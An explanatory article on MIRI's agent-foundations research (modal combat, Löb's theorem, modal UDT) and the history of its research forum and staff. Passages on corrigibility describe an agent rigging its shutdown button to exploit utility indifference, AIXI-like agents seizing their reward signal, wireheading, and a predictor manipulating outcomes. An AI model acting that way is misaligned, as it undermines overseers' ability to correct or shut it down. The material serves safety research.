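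A modal agent also checks only a limited number of levels. WaitFairBot is a family of FairBots that defect at every level up to a chosen number K, so up to that level they are indistinguishable from DefectBot. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will therefore fail to cooperate with WaitFairBot if K is large enough, although cooperation would be better for both.

JustBot cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with FairBot. A program can exploit JustBot by recognising FairBot's exact code, cooperating with FairBot and defecting against everyone else. No modal agent can do this, because modal agents cannot tell JustBot from FairBot. So a program may look safe among modal agents but be easy for other programs to exploit.

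Barasz and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot may be good enough against opponents likely to arise naturally, which would exclude TrollBot and JustBot, but they have not formalized that claim. They answer "In a word, no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. The model requires a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and possibly impractical amounts of computation. It also does not solve the problem of bargaining, since programs like FairBot still have to settle on one outcome in games with several good ones.

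### LaVictoire's primer and its readers

LaVictoire's primer on Löb's theorem began as an introductory workshop talk about the surprising number of MIRI papers that used the theorem. MIRI announced the written version in *New report* on 18 March 2015, the day the forum opened to the public. LaVictoire wrote it for people who had some experience with mathematical proofs and programming but knew no logic beyond the usual logical operators.

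The 27 pages alternate between short courses in logic and their uses. LaVictoire starts with an imaginary AI, Deep Thought 1.0, that wants to build a more capable Deep Thought 2.0 and needs to trust its successor's deductions. To explain why this is hard, he covers programs that refer to their own code, then Löb's theorem. The first applications are the Löbian obstacle, cooperation between FairBots and the spurious counterfactuals of the 5-and-10 problem. He then introduces models, including nonstandard ones, and applies them to systems that reason about their own probabilities. The last course covers provability logic, which he uses for modal combat and modal decision theory.

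One reader noted that numerical methods often solve particular cases of problems that are intractable in general, and asked why trust between agents had to be possible in pure logic. LaVictoire answered this question with the streetlight comparison and agreed that the notes needed more motivation.

Another reader suggested that an agent that can't prove its successor is reliable might get around the obstacle by proving "if I am reliable, then so is my successor". LaVictoire took this to mean a system that assumes its own consistency as an axiom, which by Löb's theorem is inconsistent. A third commenter thought the suggestion was milder, and that the agent would act if it could prove that the action is good if its present system is consistent. That avoids the contradiction, but the agent still couldn't approve a successor with a stronger proof system.

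Someone also asked why a strong AI could not solve the problem itself. One answer was that an AI of roughly human ability might find a makeshift solution that changes its successor's values. The successor might be clever enough to solve the problem properly and preserve the wrong values permanently.

Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* shows that FairBots can still cooperate when their computing power is limited. Critch studies a FairBot that considers only proofs of up to k symbols. The original argument does not carry over automatically, because the proof that two such programs cooperate must itself fit within the limit. A proof that checked every possible proof one by one would need far more than k symbols. Critch instead treats k as a variable and reasons about the whole search at once, so the proof's length grows much more slowly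 than k. For large enough k, the proof fits and the two programs cooperate.

In its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy wrote that MIRI believed obstacles to formal proof would also be obstacles for practical reasoners. MIRI replied that the systems it had in mind need not be like theorem provers "in any stronger sense than humans are". Critch's result leaves open whether people cooperate in a similar way. *Löbian emotional processing of emergent cooperation*, a later post, answers "probably sometimes" but warns that for people the theorem's conclusion can fail even when its assumptions hold.

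A critic of MIRI complained more generally that new theorems about the decision theory of modal agents were bound to come easily, because MIRI had invented the subject and nobody else studied it. That is a fair point about novelty, but the underlying game is older than MIRI, and FairBot does fix a weakness in CliqueBot.

### Modal UDT

LaVictoire's primer ends with programs that face a decision problem instead of an opponent. A program using updateless decision theory (UDT) first looks for the best policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, and then follows it. For example, paying a blackmailer may look better than refusing once the threat has been made, but a known policy of refusing keeps most blackmailers away.

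To compare policies, a program has to consider what would happen if it did something that, given its code, it will not do. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, discuss two ways to make sense of this, one of which uses proof search. Slepnev put the proof-search approach into the language of provability logic, and the result became known as modal UDT. It works as follows:

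1. Start with the best possible outcome.
2. For each action in order, search for a proof that taking this action leads to that outcome. Take the first action for which there is a proof.
3. If there is none, move on to the next-best outcome and repeat.
4. If no outcome yields a proof, take a default action.

*From halting oracles to modal logic* applies a simple version of this to a choice between two actions, one paying 10 and the other 5. Suppose the second action pays 10. The program first looks for a proof that the first action pays 10. If PA had such a proof, the program would take the first action and get 5, so PA would have proved something false. PA is sound, so there is no such proof. The program then finds a proof that the second action pays 10, directly from the description of the problem, and takes that action.

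In February 2015 Fallenstein and Soares wrote a short Haskell program that computes what modal UDT does, building on code that Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff had written for modal combat. Fallenstein reported the program's result for a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can take either a closed box or both that box and another containing $1,000. A predictor called Omega puts $1 million in the closed box if PA proves that the agent will take only that box.

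We can work this out with the same levels as before. Let modal UDT search for proofs in PA, and let it consider taking one box before taking both:

| Level | First proof it finds | Action | Closed box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | taking one box yields $1,001,000 | takes one | full |
| 1 | taking both yields $1,001,000 | takes both | full |
| 2 | taking both yields $1,001,000 | takes both | empty |
| 3 | taking one box yields $1,000,000 | takes one | empty |
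| 4 and above | none | takes the default | empty |

So modal UDT takes its default action and gets at most $1,000. A program that always takes one box would get $1 million, because PA can easily prove what it does. Fallenstein and her colleagues thought they had proved a different answer on a whiteboard. When the code's output contradicted the proof, they rechecked it and found a mistake.

### When modal UDT is optimal

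Fallenstein's theorems about modal UDT concern "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's action and not on how the agent chose it. No modal decision theory does best on every fair problem. For each theory, Fallenstein constructed an "evil" problem that punishes whatever action that theory takes and rewards a different one. The problem still counts as fair because any agent that takes the rewarded action gets the reward.

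She also proved that for each fair problem there are true axioms that make modal UDT choose optimally. The simplest way is to add axioms that list what each action leads to. The agent can then prove that the best action has the best outcome, and since its axioms are true, it cannot prove that any action does better. But the extra axioms practically give the agent the answer.

In *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein reduced what the agent has to know. Modal UDT does at least as well as another modal decision theory on a problem if modal UDT's proof system can prove what the other theory would do and what it would get. She and Herreshoff then found that PA+n suffices for large enough n, because every sentence involved has reached its final value by some level. The n required depends on the problem, so each version of modal UDT still has its own evil problem. As *Third-person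 counterfactuals* points out, these results show that no other agent would have done better, but not whether the same agent would have done better with a different action.

LaVictoire showed that the result does not extend to problems with a predictor such as Omega. In two such problems, the agent goes left or right. It wins the first if PA proves that it goes left, and the second if PA proves that it goes right. An agent that always goes in the same direction can win either problem, but no modal decision theory wins both. Everything is provable at level 0, so the theory must make the same choice in both problems at that level. If that choice is left, PA cannot prove that the agent goes right, and the agent loses the second problem.

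A comment under *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* is about the case where the predictor uses PA+100 instead. The obstacle then disappears, because PA+100 excludes the lowest hundred levels and the agent can tell the two problems apart.

Modal UDT remains one of the few decision theories of its kind that exist as code. In *Algorithmic formalization of FDT*, a LessWrong user asks for a program that takes a decision problem and returns the answer given by functional decision theory, a family of theories closely related to UDT. One commenter recommends the Haskell version of modal UDT, but notes that the algorithm as stated needs a hypercomputer, a machine that could complete an infinite search. The Haskell program avoids that search by evaluating formulas, so it works only for problems that someone has already translated into provability logic.

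## 2014 to 2026: How the forum was run, and where the two writers went

Fallenstein posted the results of her modal UDT program in February 2015, a month before the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum opened to new contributors. Until then only invited members could write there, and most of them came from a closed email group on decision theory that the forum replaced.

She had also written the site's first welcome post, in which she asked readers to suggest a name. She thanked Elliott Jin for helping to build the site, and Slepnev, who designed the agent in the 5-and-10 problem, for the initial push. One early reader warned that mathematical discussion is slow because proofs take time to write and digest, and asked others not to lose heart if nobody seemed to reply. The forum had been "privately active for several months" when MIRI announced it on 18 March 2015.

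### Getting in

Much of this work had appeared on LessWrong, so readers there asked why it needed its own site. According to LaVictoire's *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015), MIRI wanted a place for serious mathematical collaboration that outsiders could still find and join. The blunter explanation on LessWrong was that academics sent there to read about decision theory had wondered why the same site discussed polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter.

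The organisers took advice from the founders of MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, and borrowed its idea of earning privileges in stages:

1. A newcomer signed in with a Facebook account and posted a link to work published elsewhere, such as on a personal blog.
2. At first only members could see the link. Once one member had liked it, members could reply, and after a second like the public could see it too.
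3. A newcomer who had linked to good original work could then receive full membership, with the right to post, comment and like.

The Facebook requirement kept out spam, but also people without Facebook accounts, who according to one reader included many productive researchers in Oxford. The organisers agreed that a Google login was a high priority but had little developer time. Another newcomer's link became public after getting the two likes it needed, but the newcomer's replies to it stayed hidden from anyone not logged in.

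### The dispute over machine learning

The welcome post invited work on the problems in MIRI's technical agenda and on related topics, such as the abstract properties of goal systems. In its first version, LaVictoire also listed subjects on which moderators might close down discussion, including recent advances in AI and machine learning, existential risk, effective altruism, human rationality, and anything that "cannot (yet) be usefully formalized or modeled mathematically".

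Readers on LessWrong objected to two items on this list. The last item seemed to forbid the work of finding a formalisation, and one reader feared it would encourage people to use symbols to make vague ideas look rigorous. The exclusion of machine learning angered readers more. One called the forum an "anti-rationalist ivory tower" and promised to stay away.

LaVictoire reworded the passage to discourage "non-technical philosophizing" instead of everything informal, and "general advances" in machine learning instead of recent ones. He also restored an exception from an earlier draft of the rules for subjects applied directly to a more relevant area. A commenter who worked for MIRI while studying for a master's degree in AI said that, under the new wording, a post arguing that deep learning systems can or cannot learn human values would be on topic, but a post about their scores on standard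 tasks would not.

This settled the wording, but the underlying disagreement remained. A critic argued that safety research could not develop separately from work on actual AI systems. The critic said that recommendation engines were probably already showing whisky advertisements to alcoholics, and that building one that respected its makers' values would do some immediate good and teach researchers something. The critic also expected general AI within 10 to 15 years, and thought a theory that ignored practical limits would be useless until it was nearly complete.

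The MIRI contributor replied that small experiments in learning values would be welcome, but defended starting from theory, arguing that building a safe AI is easier with unlimited computing power, so if researchers can't solve the problem even then, they can say little about the realistic version. They could first design a safe agent around Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that weighs every computable explanation of the data, and then ask whether practical algorithms predict well enough to replace it. Methods that work on today's systems might also fail for a superintelligence, which would have to make decisions unlike any in its training data.

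Both sides appealed to history. The contributor pointed out that Alan Turing had worked out the basics of computer science before general-purpose computers existed. Others answered that Charles Babbage had designed one a century earlier for practical purposes, and that Konrad Zuse had built a working computer perhaps without knowing Turing's work. Babbage never finished his machine, so Babbage's example does not help either side much.

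A commenter made a better argument for theory by citing work on AIXI, an idealised agent that combines Solomonoff induction with planning. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would seize control of their own reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. So models with unlimited computing power can reveal a way for agents to fail. It is much less clear that a remedy found in such a model would work in a real system, which was the critic's main complaint.

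The contributor also had no plan for the critic's timescale. The contributor thought general AI was fairly unlikely within 15 years, and said that half-solutions might be worth having by then, "just in case", but did not know a good way to make them.

### What the two writers posted

In its launch announcement, MIRI highlighted eight posts from the months when the forum was private. Fallenstein wrote three and LaVictoire one. The other four were by Slepnev, Christiano, Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Within days of the launch, Fallenstein, LaVictoire and Taylor wrote digests of recent work for newcomers. Fallenstein covered ways to keep an AI under human control, LaVictoire covered updateless decision theory and provability logic, and Taylor covered reflective oracles.

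One of Fallenstein's three posts presents the modal UDT program. Another, "Utility indifference and infinite improbability drives", is about corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from one's developers. An agent that wants to maximise some utility has a reason to stop people from shutting it down, but if the designers reward shutdown too generously, it has a reason to get itself shut down. Stuart Armstrong's idea of utility indifference was to adjust the rewards so that the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing its own shutdown.

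Fallenstein first looks at the version in a MIRI paper that she had helped to write. The agent acts, sees whether anyone has pressed the shutdown button, and acts again. Let *v* be a utility function that rewards a safe shutdown, and write E for an average, given the agent's first action. The agent's adjusted utility U is:

- if nobody presses the button, U = *u*;
- if somebody does, U = *v* − E[*v*, given a press] + E[*u*, given no press].

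In the second line, the first two terms cancel on average, which leaves the average of *u* given no press. The agent therefore expects the same utility whether or not somebody presses the button, as intended. But this also makes the agent choose its first action as if nobody will ever press the button.

Suppose ordinary work is worth 10 to the agent and winning a lottery is worth 1,000. The agent can buy a ticket and build a device that presses the shutdown button unless the ticket wins. The agent has won in every case where the button isn't pressed, so it values this plan at 1,000, however poor the odds. Fallenstein calls this an "infinite improbability drive", because the agent acts as if it could make any unlikely event happen.

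Armstrong's original proposal instead sends the button's signal along a wire that has a tiny chance of failing, and the agent switches to *v* only if the signal arrives. The correction uses the average of *u* in the cases where somebody presses the button and the wire fails. If the agent cannot tamper with the wire, the lottery device does not help, because pressing the button does not remove the losing tickets from the calculation. Fallenstein could not see another way to build the drive, but she was not sure anyone could prove there was none.

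But the agent still acts on false probabilities. It plans as if the wire will fail whenever somebody presses the button, even if the true chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Fallenstein imagines it offering a businessperson a bet. The agent will make sure the button gets pressed. If the signal arrives, the agent hands over everything it owns, and if the signal fails, the businessperson pays ten times as much. Both expect to profit, and the agent loses everything.

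Fallenstein's post on predictors describes a machine whose forecasts of tennis matches can affect the matches. A machine designed only to be accurate could choose a forecast that makes itself come true. She suggested asking what an imaginary agent on the moon would forecast if it cared only about what its actions cause. That agent cannot affect the match, so it can only try to guess correctly.

A reply on the forum offered a simpler method, similar to Armstrong's wire. A device has a tiny chance of erasing each forecast before anyone reads it, and the machine tries to be right in those cases. It then gains nothing from manipulation, but its forecast describes a match whose players haven't heard it, and may be wrong if they have.

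LaVictoire's *Proposal* (2015) went in the direction the forum's critics wanted. He wrote that MIRI had so far preferred exact proofs about idealised agents to "messy heuristic analogues", but that some topics could safely be studied in both ways. He suggested building a small machine learning system that could change its own goals, and asked for help from someone with a background in the field.

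The system has a model, which makes predictions, and a criterion, which scores them. A learning procedure F repeatedly adjusts both. For example, the criterion might assign a penalty to each kind of error. If F can lower all the penalties to zero, every prediction gets a perfect score and the system has nothing left to learn. LaVictoire called this wireheading. He expected it to happen with some criteria and others to stay stable.

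F only drifts towards higher scores and cannot foresee what a change of criterion will lead to. LaVictoire therefore put a second procedure, X, on top of it:

1. X takes a random sample of the training data and runs F on it many times, starting from the current model and criterion.
2. It scores each resulting model by the criterion it started with, not by the altered one.
3. It does this for many samples, keeps the model that scores best along with that model's altered criterion, and starts again from there.

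X can therefore try out changes to its goals and judge the results by its current goals, which is a crude form of planning. LaVictoire hoped to eventually add feedback from developers and see which kinds of criteria allowed correction.

One commenter did not see the connection with corrigibility, and pointed out that machine learning often does the opposite of F. Boosting, for instance, gives more weight to the examples that the model got wrong, which makes the criterion harder to satisfy. Another commenter pointed out that X keeps whichever criterion accompanies the best model, but training a fresh model on that criterion might produce something quite different. That seems a serious problem for a study of stable goals, since the criterion may have little to do with why the model did well.

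### The move to the Alignment Forum

The forum was still in use in July 2017, when MIRI (2017) linked in its newsletter to new posts there on prediction markets and on a cooperative variant of reflective oracles. Its successor, the AI Alignment Forum, appeared in beta on 10 July 2018 and launched officially on 29 October, according to *AI Alignment Forum*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum.

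Raymond Arnold explained in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that the old site was hard to maintain and made it difficult to bring in new researchers. He and his colleagues also wanted a wider scope, since agent foundations was only one approach to alignment. They kept the semi-private format but dropped the narrow focus that had caused the quarrel in 2015. The early posts, including Fallenstein's on utility indifference, are now on the Alignment Forum.

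### LaVictoire and the machine learning agenda

In August 2016 MIRI announced that about half its research would go to a new agenda led by Taylor, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (AAMLS). The agenda assumed that highly capable AI would be broadly similar to existing machine learning systems. One participant in *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, called this a relatively pessimistic scenario, in which general AI arrives soon and is based on principles not much clearer than those of deep learning.

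Soares, who wrote the August plan, named five people expected to make progress on it: LaVictoire, Taylor, Critch, Armstrong and Ryan Carey. The work suited LaVictoire, who had proposed experiments with learning systems at the forum's launch. Fallenstein stayed with the older agenda. Soares expected her to concentrate on logical uncertainty, decision theory and agents that are part of the world they reason about. He also expected her to return occasionally to trust between agents, where he saw no major theoretical breakthrough since her model polymorphism.

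MIRI graded its own progress from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), and set out the results in MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*:

| Research area | 2015 result | 2016 forecast | 2016 result | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and world-models | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

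Most AAMLS work belonged to the areas in the last two rows, both of which fell short of forecast in 2016. Vingean reflection, the study of how an agent can trust a more intelligent one, did far better than forecast after MIRI had lowered its priority. The grades are weak evidence about the new agenda's prospects, because they measure only the largest result in each area and the agenda had existed for only part of the year.

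The progress on Vingean reflection came mostly from probabilistic reasoning and fixed-point methods. In decision theory too, MIRI was now using logical inductors and reflective oracles instead of provability. Fallenstein had worked on reflective oracles, but LaVictoire's contributions to modal combat and modal UDT belonged to the provability-based approach that MIRI was moving away from.

The same update reported that MIRI's senior staff now expected general AI sooner. One reason was AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the best human Go players without, in MIRI's view, any large conceptual advance. MIRI also began exploratory research that it would keep private until at least late 2017, partly to avoid helping others build general AI faster.

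On 4 July 2017 MIRI published *Updates to the research team, and a major donation*, which begins with a gift of $1.01 million from an investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In its *July 2017 Newsletter*, MIRI reported "the departure of Patrick LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor" but gave no reason for either departure. It also said that its research priorities had shifted somewhat, and that the shift reflected the two departures and the arrival of four new full-time researchers.

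In its review of 2017, published late in 2018, MIRI wrote that it had reduced its focus on AAMLS because the work had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other agendas. It also said it had spent less than planned, mainly because the AAMLS researchers had moved on to other projects "on good terms". MIRI did not say that LaVictoire left because the agenda was failing. Losing both him and Taylor, who led the agenda, in the same summer could itself have made the work harder to continue.

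The outcome is a little surprising given the shorter forecasts. If general AI might arrive soon and resemble existing machine learning, research that assumed this should have become more valuable. MIRI said it still considered the AAMLS problems highly important and returned to them regularly.

### Fallenstein's place at MIRI

Fallenstein was not among those who left MIRI in 2017. A copy of MIRI's staff page saved in December 2024 lists her among its full-time research staff. The copy is weak evidence by itself that she still worked there, because it also lists Abram Demski and describes him as still completing the doctorate he was working on when MIRI hired him in 2016. That August, Demski (2024) had written in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated its Agent Foundations team and that he had been out of a job for over a month. By then, MIRI had made policy and communications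 its main focus.

Longterm Wiki's *Team* preserves a later copy of the staff page, from 20 March 2026, after MIRI had redesigned it and added new employees. Demski's name is gone from the alphabetical list of staff, but Fallenstein's is still there, with "Research" as her role. Sam Eisenstat, another researcher from the agent foundations years, is also still listed. MIRI evidently revised the list after the team closed and kept Fallenstein on it, though her listed role is too general to show what she works on.

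Her publications are not a reliable guide to that either. Soares's plan of August 2016 describes her projects in some detail, but from early 2017 MIRI increasingly withheld its research results, so a MIRI researcher could have done a great deal of work since then without publishing any of it.
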